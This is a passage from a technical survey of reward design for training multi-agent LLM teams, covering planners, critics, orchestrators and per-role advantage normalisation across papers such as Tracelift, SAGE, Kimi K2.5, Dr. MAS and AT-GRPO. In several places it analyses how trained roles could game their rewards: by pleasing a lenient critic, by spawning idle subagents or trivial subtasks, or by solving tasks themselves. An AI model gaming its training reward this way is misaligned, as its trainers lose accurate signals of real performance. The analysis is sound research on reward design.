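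Si and colleagues report that training took about 50 iterations, compared with about 400 for the method that trained their expert executor, and describe this as an eightfold reduction. The comparison leaves out the expert's own training, which had to be completed before the expert could score any plans. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having varied executors.

### Making quality count only when the plan helps

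A plan can raise the executor's success rate and still contain false reasoning. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combine measured help with a judgement of the text itself. In their method, Tracelift, the planner writes a reasoning trace for a maths or programming problem, and a frozen executor from the same model family turns it into the final answer or program. The planner's reward is

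$$\mathcal R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,q\,u, \qquad u = \hat p_{\text{with}} - \hat p_{\text{without}}$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ is the checked result of the executor's work, and $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. The uplift $u$ is the change in the executor's success rate, estimated from three runs with the trace and three without.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three runs without help.

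| Trace | Quality $q$ | Success with the trace | Uplift $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | +2/3 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | +2/3 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 of 3 | −1/3 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 of 3 | −1/3 | −0.05 |

Higher quality increases a trace's reward if the trace helps the executor, and increases its penalty if the trace hurts. The larger penalty makes some sense if persuasive but misleading text is the greater danger. If the executor already solves the problem every time, no trace can improve its success rate, so higher quality can't increase the reward.

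The quality score comes from a separate reward model that Han and colleagues trained on 6,000 groups of traces. Each group has one good trace and several copies in which a language model inserted errors, such as a missed edge case or a wrong unit. A language-model judge, which also saw the correct result, rated every trace on five criteria. The reward model learned to predict these ratings without seeing the correct result. On new maths problems, it ranked the good trace above a flawed one in 99.15% of pairs. However, the test errors came from the same process as the training errors, and a planner's own mistakes may look different.

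Han and colleagues then changed one part of the reward at a time. The table shows the average percentage of programs that passed their tests when the planner's base model was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Planner's reward | Programs passing (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.49 |
| Execution result only | 52.28 |
| Execution result and quality, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Quality times uplift, without the execution result | 52.69 |
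| Full reward, with a general model as judge | 51.54 |
| Full reward, with the trained reward model | 54.89 |

Quality without uplift did 0.73 points worse than the execution result alone. This fits the argument that a plausible trace does not necessarily help the executor, though a difference this small could be noise.

The most informative comparison replaced the trained reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rating criteria. The average fell from 54.89% to 51.54%. In the training logs, this judge gave 573 of 600 traces (95.5%) a perfect score of 1, so its scores rarely distinguished between traces for the same problem. That leaves little in the reward beyond the execution result plus the uplift, both of which measure whether the executor succeeded. GRPO also subtracts the group average, which removes the unaided success rate if all traces for a problem share it.

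That run was therefore close to execution-only training with a few extra samples, and it scored about as well as execution-only training did. The result shows that a judge that approves nearly everything adds no information, but not that judged rewards are harmful or that a larger judge would be as lenient. A trusted judge is still needed, because the successful reward model was itself trained on a language model's ratings.

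Some of these differences may be chance. Estimating the uplift from five runs instead of three should make the reward more accurate, yet the average dropped to 53.18%, below the 53.75% with a single run. Han and colleagues suggest that too much averaging blurs useful contrasts between traces. Ordinary variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation, and would make the 2.61-point gain over execution-only training less certain. However, Tracelift beat execution-only training with all three base models on all eight benchmarks, which is evidence that the gain is real, though a few of the differences were tiny.

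One example shows how a trace can mislead an executor. The task is to count the vowels in a word, where "y" counts only at the end. The planner trained on execution results alone listed "y" among the ordinary vowels and also described a separate adjustment for a final "y", so the executor could count it twice. The Tracelift planner kept the final "y" separate from the ordinary vowels. Its traces were also shorter late in training, averaging 136 tokens compared with 166, so the extra reward didn't simply favour longer plans.

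In maths, the planner may be learning to solve the problems itself, as MALT's verifier did. The trained Qwen2.5-7B planner scored 70.19% across four benchmarks when it wrote the final answers itself and 69.23% when the frozen executor wrote them, so the executor did not improve the score. The code criteria include a rule against writing out the finished program, but the maths criteria don't, so a trace that works through the whole calculation can earn full marks for quality. Rewarding measured help doesn't prevent this, and it didn't for Caddie's critic either.

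### A critic that nobody checks

Running an executor several times for every plan is expensive. *SAGE* avoids this by having a critic read the plan and score it from 1 to 10 for clarity, completeness, correctness, feasibility and efficiency. One language model plays all four roles. A challenger invents problems, a planner outlines a solution, a solver answers, and the critic scores both the problems and the plans. The planner's reward is

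$$r_p = 0.5\,s_p + 0.5\,r_f$$

where $s_p$ is the critic's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $r_f$ measures whether the plan has the required format. If $s_p$ is below 0.3, the solver answers without seeing the plan. On the critic's scale, the cut-off falls between 3 and 4, and the critic's instructions describe scores of 1 to 3 as poor.

The planner's reward doesn't depend on the solver's result. If the critic gives the plan "add the discounts and take 30% off" 8 out of 10, $s_p$ is 7/9 and the planner's reward is 0.89, whatever price the solver submits. However, the plan's score makes up a fifth of the solver's reward, even though the solver had no part in writing the plan.

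This depends on the critic scoring plans accurately, but the critic is rewarded only for putting its score in the right format. A program checks the solver's answers, and because all four roles share weights, learning to solve problems may indirectly improve the model's judgement of plans. The same updates also train the planner to write plans that the critic scores highly, so errors in the critic's scoring can make the plans worse without lowering the planner's reward.

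The printed rescaling formula also has an error. It rescales only scores above 1 and leaves those between 0 and 1 unchanged, so a plan rated 1 out of 10, the lowest possible rating, gets $s_p = 1$, the highest possible score. If the training code follows the formula, these plans also reach the solver, but the code may well handle this case differently.

SAGE improved the average over nine maths and code benchmarks from 47.6% to 50.1% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 40.4% to 42.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one. On the stronger Qwen3-4B model, the gain was only 0.2 points. The component tests switched off training for the challenger, the solver and the critic one at a time, but never for the planner, so they don't show how much the planner's reward contributed.

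In one longer run with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 69.5% and then fell to 61.6% by step 240. The paper suggests that the model had specialised too much on problems it had written itself. The same decline could occur if the critic's judgements became less useful during training. The system already records a critic score and a checked answer for each planned problem, so comparing the two during training would be an easy way to test this.

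### Freezing everyone but the planner

When all roles learn at once, a plan can score better than an earlier one just because the executor has improved. Freezing the executor removes this source of change. The same executor then carries out every plan for a given task, so any difference in results comes from the plans or from chance.

*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a system that answers questions by searching for information. An 8-billion-parameter planner proposes a search plan, and a 7-billion-parameter executor searches and answers. After seeing the result, the planner can revise its plan once. The executor is trained first, learning to follow plans and use the search tools while the planner stays frozen. Then the executor is frozen and the planner is trained. This order makes sense because good plans would score poorly if the executor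 couldn't follow them.

The planner's reward in the second stage combines four scores, each 1 or 0:

$$r = 0.7\,(\text{final answer correct}) + 0.2\,(\text{first answer correct}) + 0.05\,(\text{right choice about replanning}) + 0.05\,(\text{format})$$

The right choice is to replan when the first answer is wrong and to stop when it is right. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares each answer with the known correct one.

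| First answer | Does the planner revise its plan? | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | no | right | 1.00 |
| right | yes | right | 0.95 |
| wrong | yes | right | 0.80 |
| right | yes | wrong | 0.25 |
| wrong | yes | wrong | 0.10 |
| wrong | no | wrong | 0.05 |

The reward strongly favours a correct first answer and makes a revision worth trying whenever the first answer is wrong. But it still depends almost entirely on the outcome, so a bad plan gets full reward whenever the frozen executor can reach the right answer anyway. Freezing the executor makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the plan was needed.

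During testing, the planner keeps learning while the executor stays frozen. After each batch of test questions, the system receives the correct answers and updates the planner before the next batch. In this setting, the system averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks that combine images and text, compared with 48.1% for the best competing memory system and 44.7% for a trained executor with no memory. The systems also differ in how they store past searches, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the planner's training.

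Qiao and colleagues also tried updating the planner at test time without known answers. Three copies of the 32-billion-parameter model reviewed each search for logic, use of sources and completeness, and a fourth combined their reports into a verdict. Accuracy averaged 50.6%, three percentage points below the version with known answers. The same model also graded the final test answers, but it did so by comparing them with the known answers.

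### Kimi's orchestrator

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models, but *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes training a planner in a model with about a trillion parameters. The planner is an orchestrator that breaks a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. In Zhang's survey, it is the clearest public example of a company training an orchestrator.

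Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen copies from earlier in the model's training, and the orchestrator treats their replies like search results. According to the report, the subagents are kept frozen because the final result doesn't show which of them worked well, and because training all the agents together is unstable.

Freezing the subagents solves only part of the credit problem. The orchestrator can still lose reward when it divides the work well but a weak subagent fails. But no subagent learns the wrong lesson from the failure, and over many runs with the same subagents, the orchestrator can learn which kinds of subtask they handle well. However, it adapts to the subagents it trained with. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computation and moved to larger ones later, so the final orchestrator had at least trained with more than one kind of subagent.

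The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The performance term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. According to the report, an orchestrator trained with this reward alone tends to end up doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ counters this by rewarding the creation of subagents. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator can still raise $r_{\text{finish}}$ by assigning trivial subtasks, since they are the easiest to complete.

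Moonshot makes both extra rewards temporary. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the final result earns a reward. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work early, then shifting towards success on the task. This schedule gives the orchestrator a chance to discover that delegation can help, without making delegation a permanent goal.

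The training also limits time instead of total work. It counts critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

At each stage $t$, the count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to hand out work and three subagents take 4, 6 and 20 steps, the count for the stage is 21. Splitting the same 30 subagent steps evenly, 10 each, lowers it to 11. A fourth subagent that repeats someone else's work in 10 steps would not raise the count, so the limit rewards balanced division but does not penalize this kind of waste.

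An outside test hints that some waste remains. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents each orchestrator kept running at once and how much time this saved over running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This single comparison is between models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that the early reward for parallel work had a lasting effect.

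Moonshot's own tests compare the swarm with a single agent. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many separate facts, the F1 score rose from 72.7 to 79.0, and the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. However, a single agent that discarded old material from its working text reached 74.9%. Each subagent starts with fresh working text, so much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping old material out of that text rather than from skilful planning. The swarm could also do far more work in total, since each subagent could take up to 100 steps.

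### What each kind of score requires

The methods differ in how they learn whether a plan was good, and this largely determines where a trainer can use them.

| Method | Result it must be able to check | Executor runs for each plan | Judgement of the plan itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | completion score from the simulator | four, by two executors | none |
| Han and colleagues | program tests or a known answer | at least six | trained reward model |
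| *SAGE* | none for the planner's reward | none | critic sharing the planner's weights |
| Qiao and colleagues | known answer | one, or two if the planner revises | none |
| *Kimi K2.5* | score for the whole task | one run of the whole swarm | none |

The runs without a plan don't depend on which plan is being scored, so a trainer can reuse them for every plan in a group. With eight plans for one problem, Tracelift would then need 27 runs instead of 48. That many runs is practical in a simulated house or a maths problem, but may not be in a research task that takes hours. A plan carried out in the real world also can't always be run twice from the same starting point.

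When the result can be checked and runs take little compute, measuring the plan's effect on a frozen executor seems the safest choice, because a planner can't raise its score merely by sounding sensible. The results for EAGLET also suggest using more than one executor. Tracelift's test of a judge suggests that sounding sensible might be enough to raise a planner's score in SAGE. In that test, a 7-billion-parameter model with detailed instructions approved almost every trace. SAGE uses models of about that size or smaller to judge plans, and the planner's reward includes no execution result to correct their judgments.

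Reviewers can judge a planner usefully without a known answer. In Memory Intelligence Agent, a planner that relied on reviewers' judgements came within three points of the version with known answers. The reviewers were larger than the planner and read the whole search, including the sources it found and the answer it reached. SAGE's critic, by contrast, has to score a plan before anyone has tried it.

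## Can outputs from different roles be compared on one scale?

In *SAGE*, the planner's reward depends on a critic's assessment, the solver's depends mainly on a check of its answer, and the critic's depends only on formatting. A score of 0.7 therefore means something different for each role. GRPO compares scores within a group, so whether an output counts as good depends on which outputs it is grouped with.

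When one model answers the same question several times, the rewards all come from the same distribution, so their mean is a fair estimate of the model's usual reward on that question. In a team, the prompt also contains the role's instructions and whatever the other roles have written. The prompt therefore differs between a planner and a verifier, and even between a solver's first turn and its second, which includes feedback.

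Suppose planner outputs receive an average reward of 0.8 and verifier outputs receive 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A group with equal numbers of each has a mean reward of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

| Output | Score | Advantage in the pooled group | Advantage within its own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.9 | +1.30 | +1 |
| Poor plan | 0.7 | +0.56 | −1 |
| Good verification | 0.4 | −0.56 | +1 |
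| Poor verification | 0.2 | −1.30 | −1 |

Pooling reinforces the poor plan and discourages the good verification. The good plan still gets a higher advantage than the poor one, but pooling shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.74 and then adds 0.93 to both.

The extra 0.93 does harm mostly by adding noise. A model can't make all its plans more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. With enough samples, the extra would cancel out and good plans would still gain on poor ones. With only a few samples it doesn't cancel, so each update tends to make the plans the model happened to write more likely, good or bad, and the others less likely.

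### Different averages from the same reward

A shared reward doesn't remove the problem if some roles act more often in runs that go badly. The search team in *Dr. MAS* shows how this can happen. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If the team needs more, a search agent writes a query. Otherwise, an answer agent replies. Every output gets the reward for the final answer.

Suppose a team attempts the same question in five runs. In runs A, B and C, the first search finds what the team needs and the answer is right. In runs D and E, the first search finds little, the team searches twice more, and the answer is wrong.

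| Runs | Searches in each run | Reward | Search advantage, using the average over runs | Search advantage, using the search agent's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | +0.82 | +1.41 |
| D, E | 3 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.71 |

The average reward is 0.6 over the five runs but only 1/3 over the nine searches, because six of the searches are in failed runs. If the baseline is the average over runs, the searches get a mean advantage of −0.54, so training discourages the search agent's outputs overall. If the baseline is the search agent's own average, their mean advantage is zero. The answer agent acts once in every run, so its average is 0.6 either way.

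*Dr. MAS* computes a separate mean and standard deviation of the reward for each role, using the runs on one problem. It counts a run's reward once for every output the role wrote in that run.

### Why the mismatch can destabilise training

The case for this change rests on a formula for the size of a role's updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z_k\|^2\cdot\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\Delta_k$$

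Here $g_k$ is the gradient from one output of role $k$, or the change to the weights based on that output, and $z_k is the same gradient before it is multiplied by the advantage. The rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over runs, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ over the role's own outputs. The last term, $\Delta_k$, corrects for any correlation between rewards and gradients, and the paper treats it as small.

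The fraction is 1 when the role's mean and spread match those of the runs. It grows as the role's mean moves further from the overall mean or its rewards become more spread out. It is 1.22 for the search agent in the example. Normalising by the role's own statistics sets it to 1.

The paper argues that if this fraction grows without limit during training, so does the gradient. But for a fixed number of runs $N$, the fraction can't exceed $N-1$, because no value in a group of $N$ lies more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. The search experiments use groups of five, so the fraction is at most 4 and the gradient's typical length can at most double. In one of these experiments, the norm of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 before the calculation failed. The mismatch may have started the rise, but something else probably amplified it, such as one bad update leading to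 a worse one.

A fraction of 1 also doesn't prove that two roles are comparable. In the planner and verifier example, the planner's fraction is (0.01 + 0.0625)/0.0725 = 1. The updates are of normal size, but the gap between the roles accounts for 86% of the average squared advantage.

### What separate averages gained

*Dr. MAS* tested the change on the search team and on a maths team, in which a solver answers and a verifier approves the answer or sends it back once. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question, then over six benchmarks for maths or seven for search.

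| Task and model size | Single agent | Shared weights, pooled | Shared weights, per role | Separate weights, pooled | Separate weights, per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 billion | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, 8 billion | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

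Separate averages helped in all eight comparisons. The abstract reports relative gains of 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the 7-billion-parameter team with separate weights, which stopped calling the search agent when trained with pooled averages. Without that case, the average search gain is about 1.8 points.

The paper tests each change separately in the same collapsed setting. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 39.1% when each role had its own mean, to 42.9% when each had its own standard deviation, and to 43.8% with both. This shows that either change can prevent the collapse, but it is weaker evidence about which matters in a run that was already stable. Separate averages also helped when training used GSPO, a related method, instead of GRPO, raising the 3-billion-parameter search team from 34.0% to 37.1%.

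The maths gains are harder to explain as a difference between roles. If every round contains one solver output and one verifier output, the two roles have identical lists of rewards and therefore the same average, which differs from the average over runs only because longer runs count more. In that case, a single average weighted by the number of outputs would have worked just as well. Testing one would show whether the roles need separate averages in such a workflow.

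### Comparing only replies to the same prompt

A role's own average still mixes different situations. In the search example, the verifier asks for three searches in runs D and E and one in each of the others. With the verifier's own average as the baseline, its decisions to search get a mean advantage of −0.19 and its decisions to answer get +0.35. But searching again may have been the right choice after a poor first result.

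Zhao and colleagues' AT-GRPO compares outputs only if they come from the same role at the same turn and respond to the same prompt. Independent runs don't provide such groups after the first turn, because each run then has a different history and each output is alone in its group. AT-GRPO therefore has the acting role write four candidates for the same prompt at every step. The trainer scores them and computes their advantages, and the run continues from the highest-scoring one.

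Two roles over four turns produce at most 32 outputs this way, far fewer than a full tree like MALT's would. But three of the four candidates have no continuation, so the trainer can't observe whether they would have helped the next role.

Zhao and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that candidates with higher immediate scores also have better long-term prospects. This assumption is reasonable for a program that passes more tests, but doubtful in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals, where pushing a box towards its goal can trap it in a corner. Their reward for the planner includes a check for such traps, so part of the lookahead comes from a hand-written rule. The argument is also weak when candidates tie, as most early moves would if only a finished puzzle earned a point.

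### What the mixed reward contains

AT-GRPO adds a team reward and a local reward with equal weight. The local reward gives 10% to 20% of its weight to basic checks such as format, and the rest depends on the role:

| Task | Team reward | Main part of the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | share of trusted tests passed | coder: share of trusted tests passed by its code; tester: whether a correct program passes its tests |
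| Maths | final answer correct | reasoner: its own answer correct |
| Plan-Path (finding a route on a grid) | progress towards the goal | planner: move lies on a shortest path; tool user: distance has not grown |
| Sokoban | share of boxes on goals | planner: move avoids standard traps; tool user: boxes are no further from goals |

Because the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, any part of this mixture that is the same for all four candidates cancels out. The tester's four candidates at a given turn face the same program, and that program's pass rate on the trusted tests doesn't depend on which new test the tester writes. The tester's local reward gives it no incentive to find bugs, and the team reward can't supply one if the trainer scores candidates immediately, as the published algorithm does.

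The appendix describes a score that could fill this gap by measuring how many deliberately broken programs the tests catch. But the printed weights for the tester's scores add up to 1.8 instead of 1, so it is unclear which weights were used in training. For the coder, the two rewards largely measure the same thing, and 90% of its maximum reward depends on the trusted tests.

One experiment removes the detailed hints from the rewards, so the team reward is 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, and the local reward checks only the format. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The hints therefore added little on these puzzles. Because the experiment changes both rewards at once, it doesn't compare team rewards with local ones. It also leaves out programming and maths.

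### Results of finer grouping

The next table compares AT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same 8-billion-parameter teams, in percentage accuracy.

| Benchmark | Untrained team | GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
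| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO left this team worse than before training on all six programming and maths benchmarks, including two not shown here. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of different histories. That explanation fits the results at this size, but the 1.7-billion-parameter team did at least as well after ordinary GRPO as before on five of the six benchmarks. AT-GRPO also changes how the trainer samples runs, by continuing only the best candidate. The experiments don't test the grouping alone, so part of AT-GRPO's advantage may come from this sampling change.

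Training the roles together can matter more than how the trainer groups their outputs. On Plan-Path, the 1.7-billion-parameter team solved 10% of tasks before training and 82% after ordinary GRPO. With AT-GRPO, it reached 96% with shared weights and 97% with separate ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles separately and then combined them, the team reached only 16%. The jointly trained specialists were not interchangeable, as accuracy fell from 96% to 6% when they swapped roles.

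On the three programming benchmarks, the smaller team scored 2.4 points higher on average with separate weights than with shared weights. The paper's figure of 3.05 matches the average over only two of them. On OlympiadBench, the smaller team scored 39.6% with shared weights and 35.2% with separate weights, a gap the paper attributes to the overlap between the two maths roles. But the larger team did better with separate weights on both AIME tests and about equally well on OlympiadBench, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

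It is not yet known whether grouping by turn beats grouping by role alone. *Dr. MAS* compares its maths results with the published AT-GRPO figures and scores higher in five of six comparisons. The exception is AIME 2024 with separate weights, where it scores 44.6% against AT-GRPO's 57.0%. The paper acknowledges that the methods differ in more than the averages they use, and the workflows and training problems also differ. A fair test would change only the grouping.

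### What separate scales can't fix

Finer groups make comparisons fairer but contain fewer outputs. If outputs succeed half the time, the mean score of a group of four has a standard error of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for a group of eight. On harder prompts, the bigger problem is that many groups contain only failures and so provide no contrast to learn from. At a 10% success rate, this happens in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight.

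A similar problem arises when an agent is called more often in some runs than in others. If the search agent acts only in failed runs, the average of its own rewards is zero and so is every advantage, even if its queries caused the failures. In the five-run example, two runs supply six of the nine searches, so the searches amount to fewer than nine independent samples.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a role's own rewards also hides how much those rewards vary. Suppose 98 of 100 critic outputs in *SAGE* have perfect format and score 1, while two score 0. The standard deviation is 0.14, so each badly formatted output gets an advantage of −7. A role that solves half its problems gets an advantage of +1 for each one it solves. Because the roles share weights, one missing tag could affect those weights seven times as strongly as a solved problem.

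Equal advantages don't make roles equally important to the team, either. In the search team, the verifier decides whether the other roles act. *Dr. MAS* kept a 7-billion-parameter model as verifier but used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering, and accuracy stayed nearly the same as with three larger models. The paper takes this as a sign that a strong verifier is enough, though it doesn't report results for a small verifier with larger partners.

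### When pooling is safe

In a fixed workflow where every role writes once per run and receives the same reward, pooling rewards across roles is harmless. The generator, verifier and refiner in MALT's workflow would have identical lists of rewards, so averaging each role separately would change nothing. The lists would differ if the workflow let the verifier skip the refiner or call it twice.

Answers from parallel copies of one role are also good candidates for pooling. If three voters receive the same prompt and a program scores each answer separately, eight runs provide 24 comparable answers instead of eight. The larger group gives a steadier average and is more likely to contain both right and wrong answers.

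In other workflows, a trainer can use the rewards already in the training log to decide whether to pool roles. If the role and the pooled group both have a standard deviation of 0.4 and their means differ by 0.05, the fraction in the formula above is 1.016, so pooling adds little noise and gives a larger sample. If the means differ by 0.4, the fraction is 2, and the role needs its own average.

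## Do shared or role-specific rewards win when they are tested against each other?

Most papers on training teams pick one way of scoring the roles and compare the trained team with an untrained one. MarsRL scored its solver, verifier and corrector separately but had no version with one shared reward, and AT-GRPO added local rewards to a team reward without comparing the two. A few experiments do vary the reward, but in different ways. One replaces the team's score with local scores. Others keep the team's score and add an extra reward for each role, or calculate how much each message contributed to the result.

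### What a fair test holds fixed

The two teams should differ only in their reward. They should have the same base model and workflow, the same budget of turns, tokens and votes in testing, and the same number of rollouts in training. Some methods rerun part of the workflow to find out what one message contributed, and a team with a shared reward could use that computing time for more rollouts. If a method makes eight full reruns on top of eight rollouts, the shared-reward team should get sixteen rollouts.

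Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because a mixture of rewards has a weight to set for each part and a shared reward of 1 or 0 has none. Someone who tries ten mixtures and reports the best has had ten chances of a lucky run, so the shared reward should get as many attempts, perhaps with different learning rates. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

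Role-specific rewards also tend to add new information, such as whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer. A team might improve because of that information, and might have improved just as much if every role had received the new score. The cleanest test would compute the same scores for both teams and change only which scores each role receives.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* is a good illustration, because its planner, evidence selector and answer generator all share one reward:

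$$R = \alpha\,F_1 - \lambda H$$

$F_1$ measures the answer's overlap with the reference. A small frozen network estimates $H$, the risk that the answer is false, from the generator's internal activity. Compared with MMOA-RAG, an earlier multi-agent system trained for answer quality, this system's share of answers with unsupported claims was 10.7 percentage points lower with Qwen3-8B, and 5.6 and 3.3 points lower with two Llama models. The systems may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that a shared reward can be made more useful without making it role-specific.

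### Replacing the joint reward with local ones

The most direct test is in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025). Agents in roles such as planner, writer and reviewer produce documents or short programs together. The joint reward combines the quality of the work and speed with penalties for poor coordination (redundant turns, long messages, reopened decisions) and for breaking rules, such as by inventing citations.

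The ablation covers 150 writing prompts. Speed is relative to a single model doing the whole task.

| Training reward | Structure and style (%) | Turns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint reward | 98.7 | 8.3 | 3.0× |
| Joint reward, constant baseline | 96.9 | 9.8 | 2.5× |
| Joint reward, no coordination penalty | 96.1 | 10.6 | 2.3× |
| Local rewards only | 94.0 | 12.1 | 2.0× |

Local rewards did worst on every measure. The team trained with them scored about the same as the 94.2% achieved by two agents in AutoGen, a ready-made framework for conversations between models.

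The paper never defines the local rewards. The coordination penalty applies to the whole team, so a local reward may well have left it out. Removing that penalty alone lowered quality by 2.6 points and added 2.3 turns, compared with 4.7 points and 3.8 turns for switching to local rewards. More than half of the apparent harm from local rewards could therefore come from no longer penalising chatter. The joint reward also directly favours fewer turns and faster completion, so a team trained without those terms should do worse on both, whichever role receives the scores.

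Qiu and colleagues give standard errors for their main results (0.7 points for the full method and 1.9 for AutoGen) but not for the ablation. They don't name the base model or report repeating the training runs. The ablation suggests at most that a team trained with no team-level goal coordinates badly, and it provides little evidence about well-designed local rewards.

### One framework with several reward rules

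*UnityMAS-O* lets users assign any reward to any role, and its experiments use several reward rules. In two search workflows, every role receives the F1 score of the final answer, with a penalty for its own formatting errors. In a third workflow, which searches in rounds, the planner is scored on a first answer, and the roles that search, summarise and update then share the change in F1 from one round to the next.

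The programming workflow applies the same idea to test results. A planner and a coder write a program, a reflector comments on the failed tests, and the team tries again, for up to three rounds. Suppose the programs from the three rounds pass 40%, 70% and 60% of the tests.

| Roles | Reward for the change | One shared final score |
|---|---|---|
| First planner and coder | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First reflector, second planner and coder | +0.3 | 0.6 |
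| Second reflector, third planner and coder | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The shared score does not show the damage done in the last round. It also gives the planner 0.6 in every round, or 1.8 in total, while the planner's three rewards for the change in score add up to 0.6, the same as the final score. Even with rewards for changes, all roles in a round get the same reward, so a good comment loses reward if careless coding follows it.

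Training raised the share of programs that passed every test from 25.5% to 68.6% with three 4-billion-parameter models, and from 29.0% to 73.8% with three 8-billion-parameter models. The main experiments don't include this workflow trained on the shared final score, so they can't show whether rewarding changes worked better.

The results for the search workflows don't settle the question either. The workflow that searches in rounds beat both shared-score workflows in five of eight combinations of dataset and model size. With the smallest models it lost badly, scoring 0.142 on Natural Questions against 0.445 for the best shared-score workflow. But it has five trainable roles and searches repeatedly, while the others have two or three roles and a simpler sequence, so the rewards may not explain the differences in score. A much better test would be to train the programming workflow twice, once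 with each column of rewards in the table above, which the framework already supports.

### Adding a turn's own return to the team's score

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the team's score and adds a smaller one for each turn. Three agents take turns to search or answer, for up to six turns. Their roles (researcher, analyst and verifier) come from clustering the behaviour of agents in earlier rollouts. A turn earns points for things like finding supporting evidence or giving the right answer, and loses points for repeating evidence or answering too early.

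The team's advantage compares the total points of eight rollouts on the same question. Each response then receives

$$\hat A_t = A_{\text{team}} + 0.35\,\hat U_t, \qquad U_t = \sum_{t'\ge t} 0.9^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the points earned at turn $t'$, and $\hat U_t$ is $U_t$ normalised across the turns of one rollout. The extra term therefore moves credit between turns of the same rollout.

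The extra term also depends on a turn's position. Suppose a four-turn rollout earns only 1 point, for the right answer at the end. Over the four turns, $U_t$ is 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the extra terms are −0.45, −0.17, +0.14 and +0.49. The opening search loses credit even if it found the decisive passage. Points for evidence should offset some of this loss in practice, but only if the evidence check recognises the passage.

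The ablation trained four versions on MuSiQue. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference after minor clean-up.

| Roles from earlier rollouts | Turn-level return | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| yes | no | 29.5 | 39.5 |
| no | yes | 26.5 | 39.2 |
| no | no | 29.0 | 40.3 |

With the learned roles, the turn-level return produced one more correct answer in 200 and raised F1 by two points. Without them, it produced five fewer correct answers and lowered F1 by 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues see the roles and the return as complementary. That is possible, but each version was trained only once and the standard error of each exact-match score is about three points, so the results are also compatible with the return having no effect.

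The paper's main gain is much larger, from 20.0% for a team without roles to 31.5%. But the ablated version with neither component reached 29.0%, so most of that gain probably comes from some other difference in training. On HotpotQA, with all of Wikipedia to search, ExRole scored 30.0% to 30.5%, below both the team without roles (33.5%) and a team with random role prompts (34.5%).

### Paying a role for what it changed

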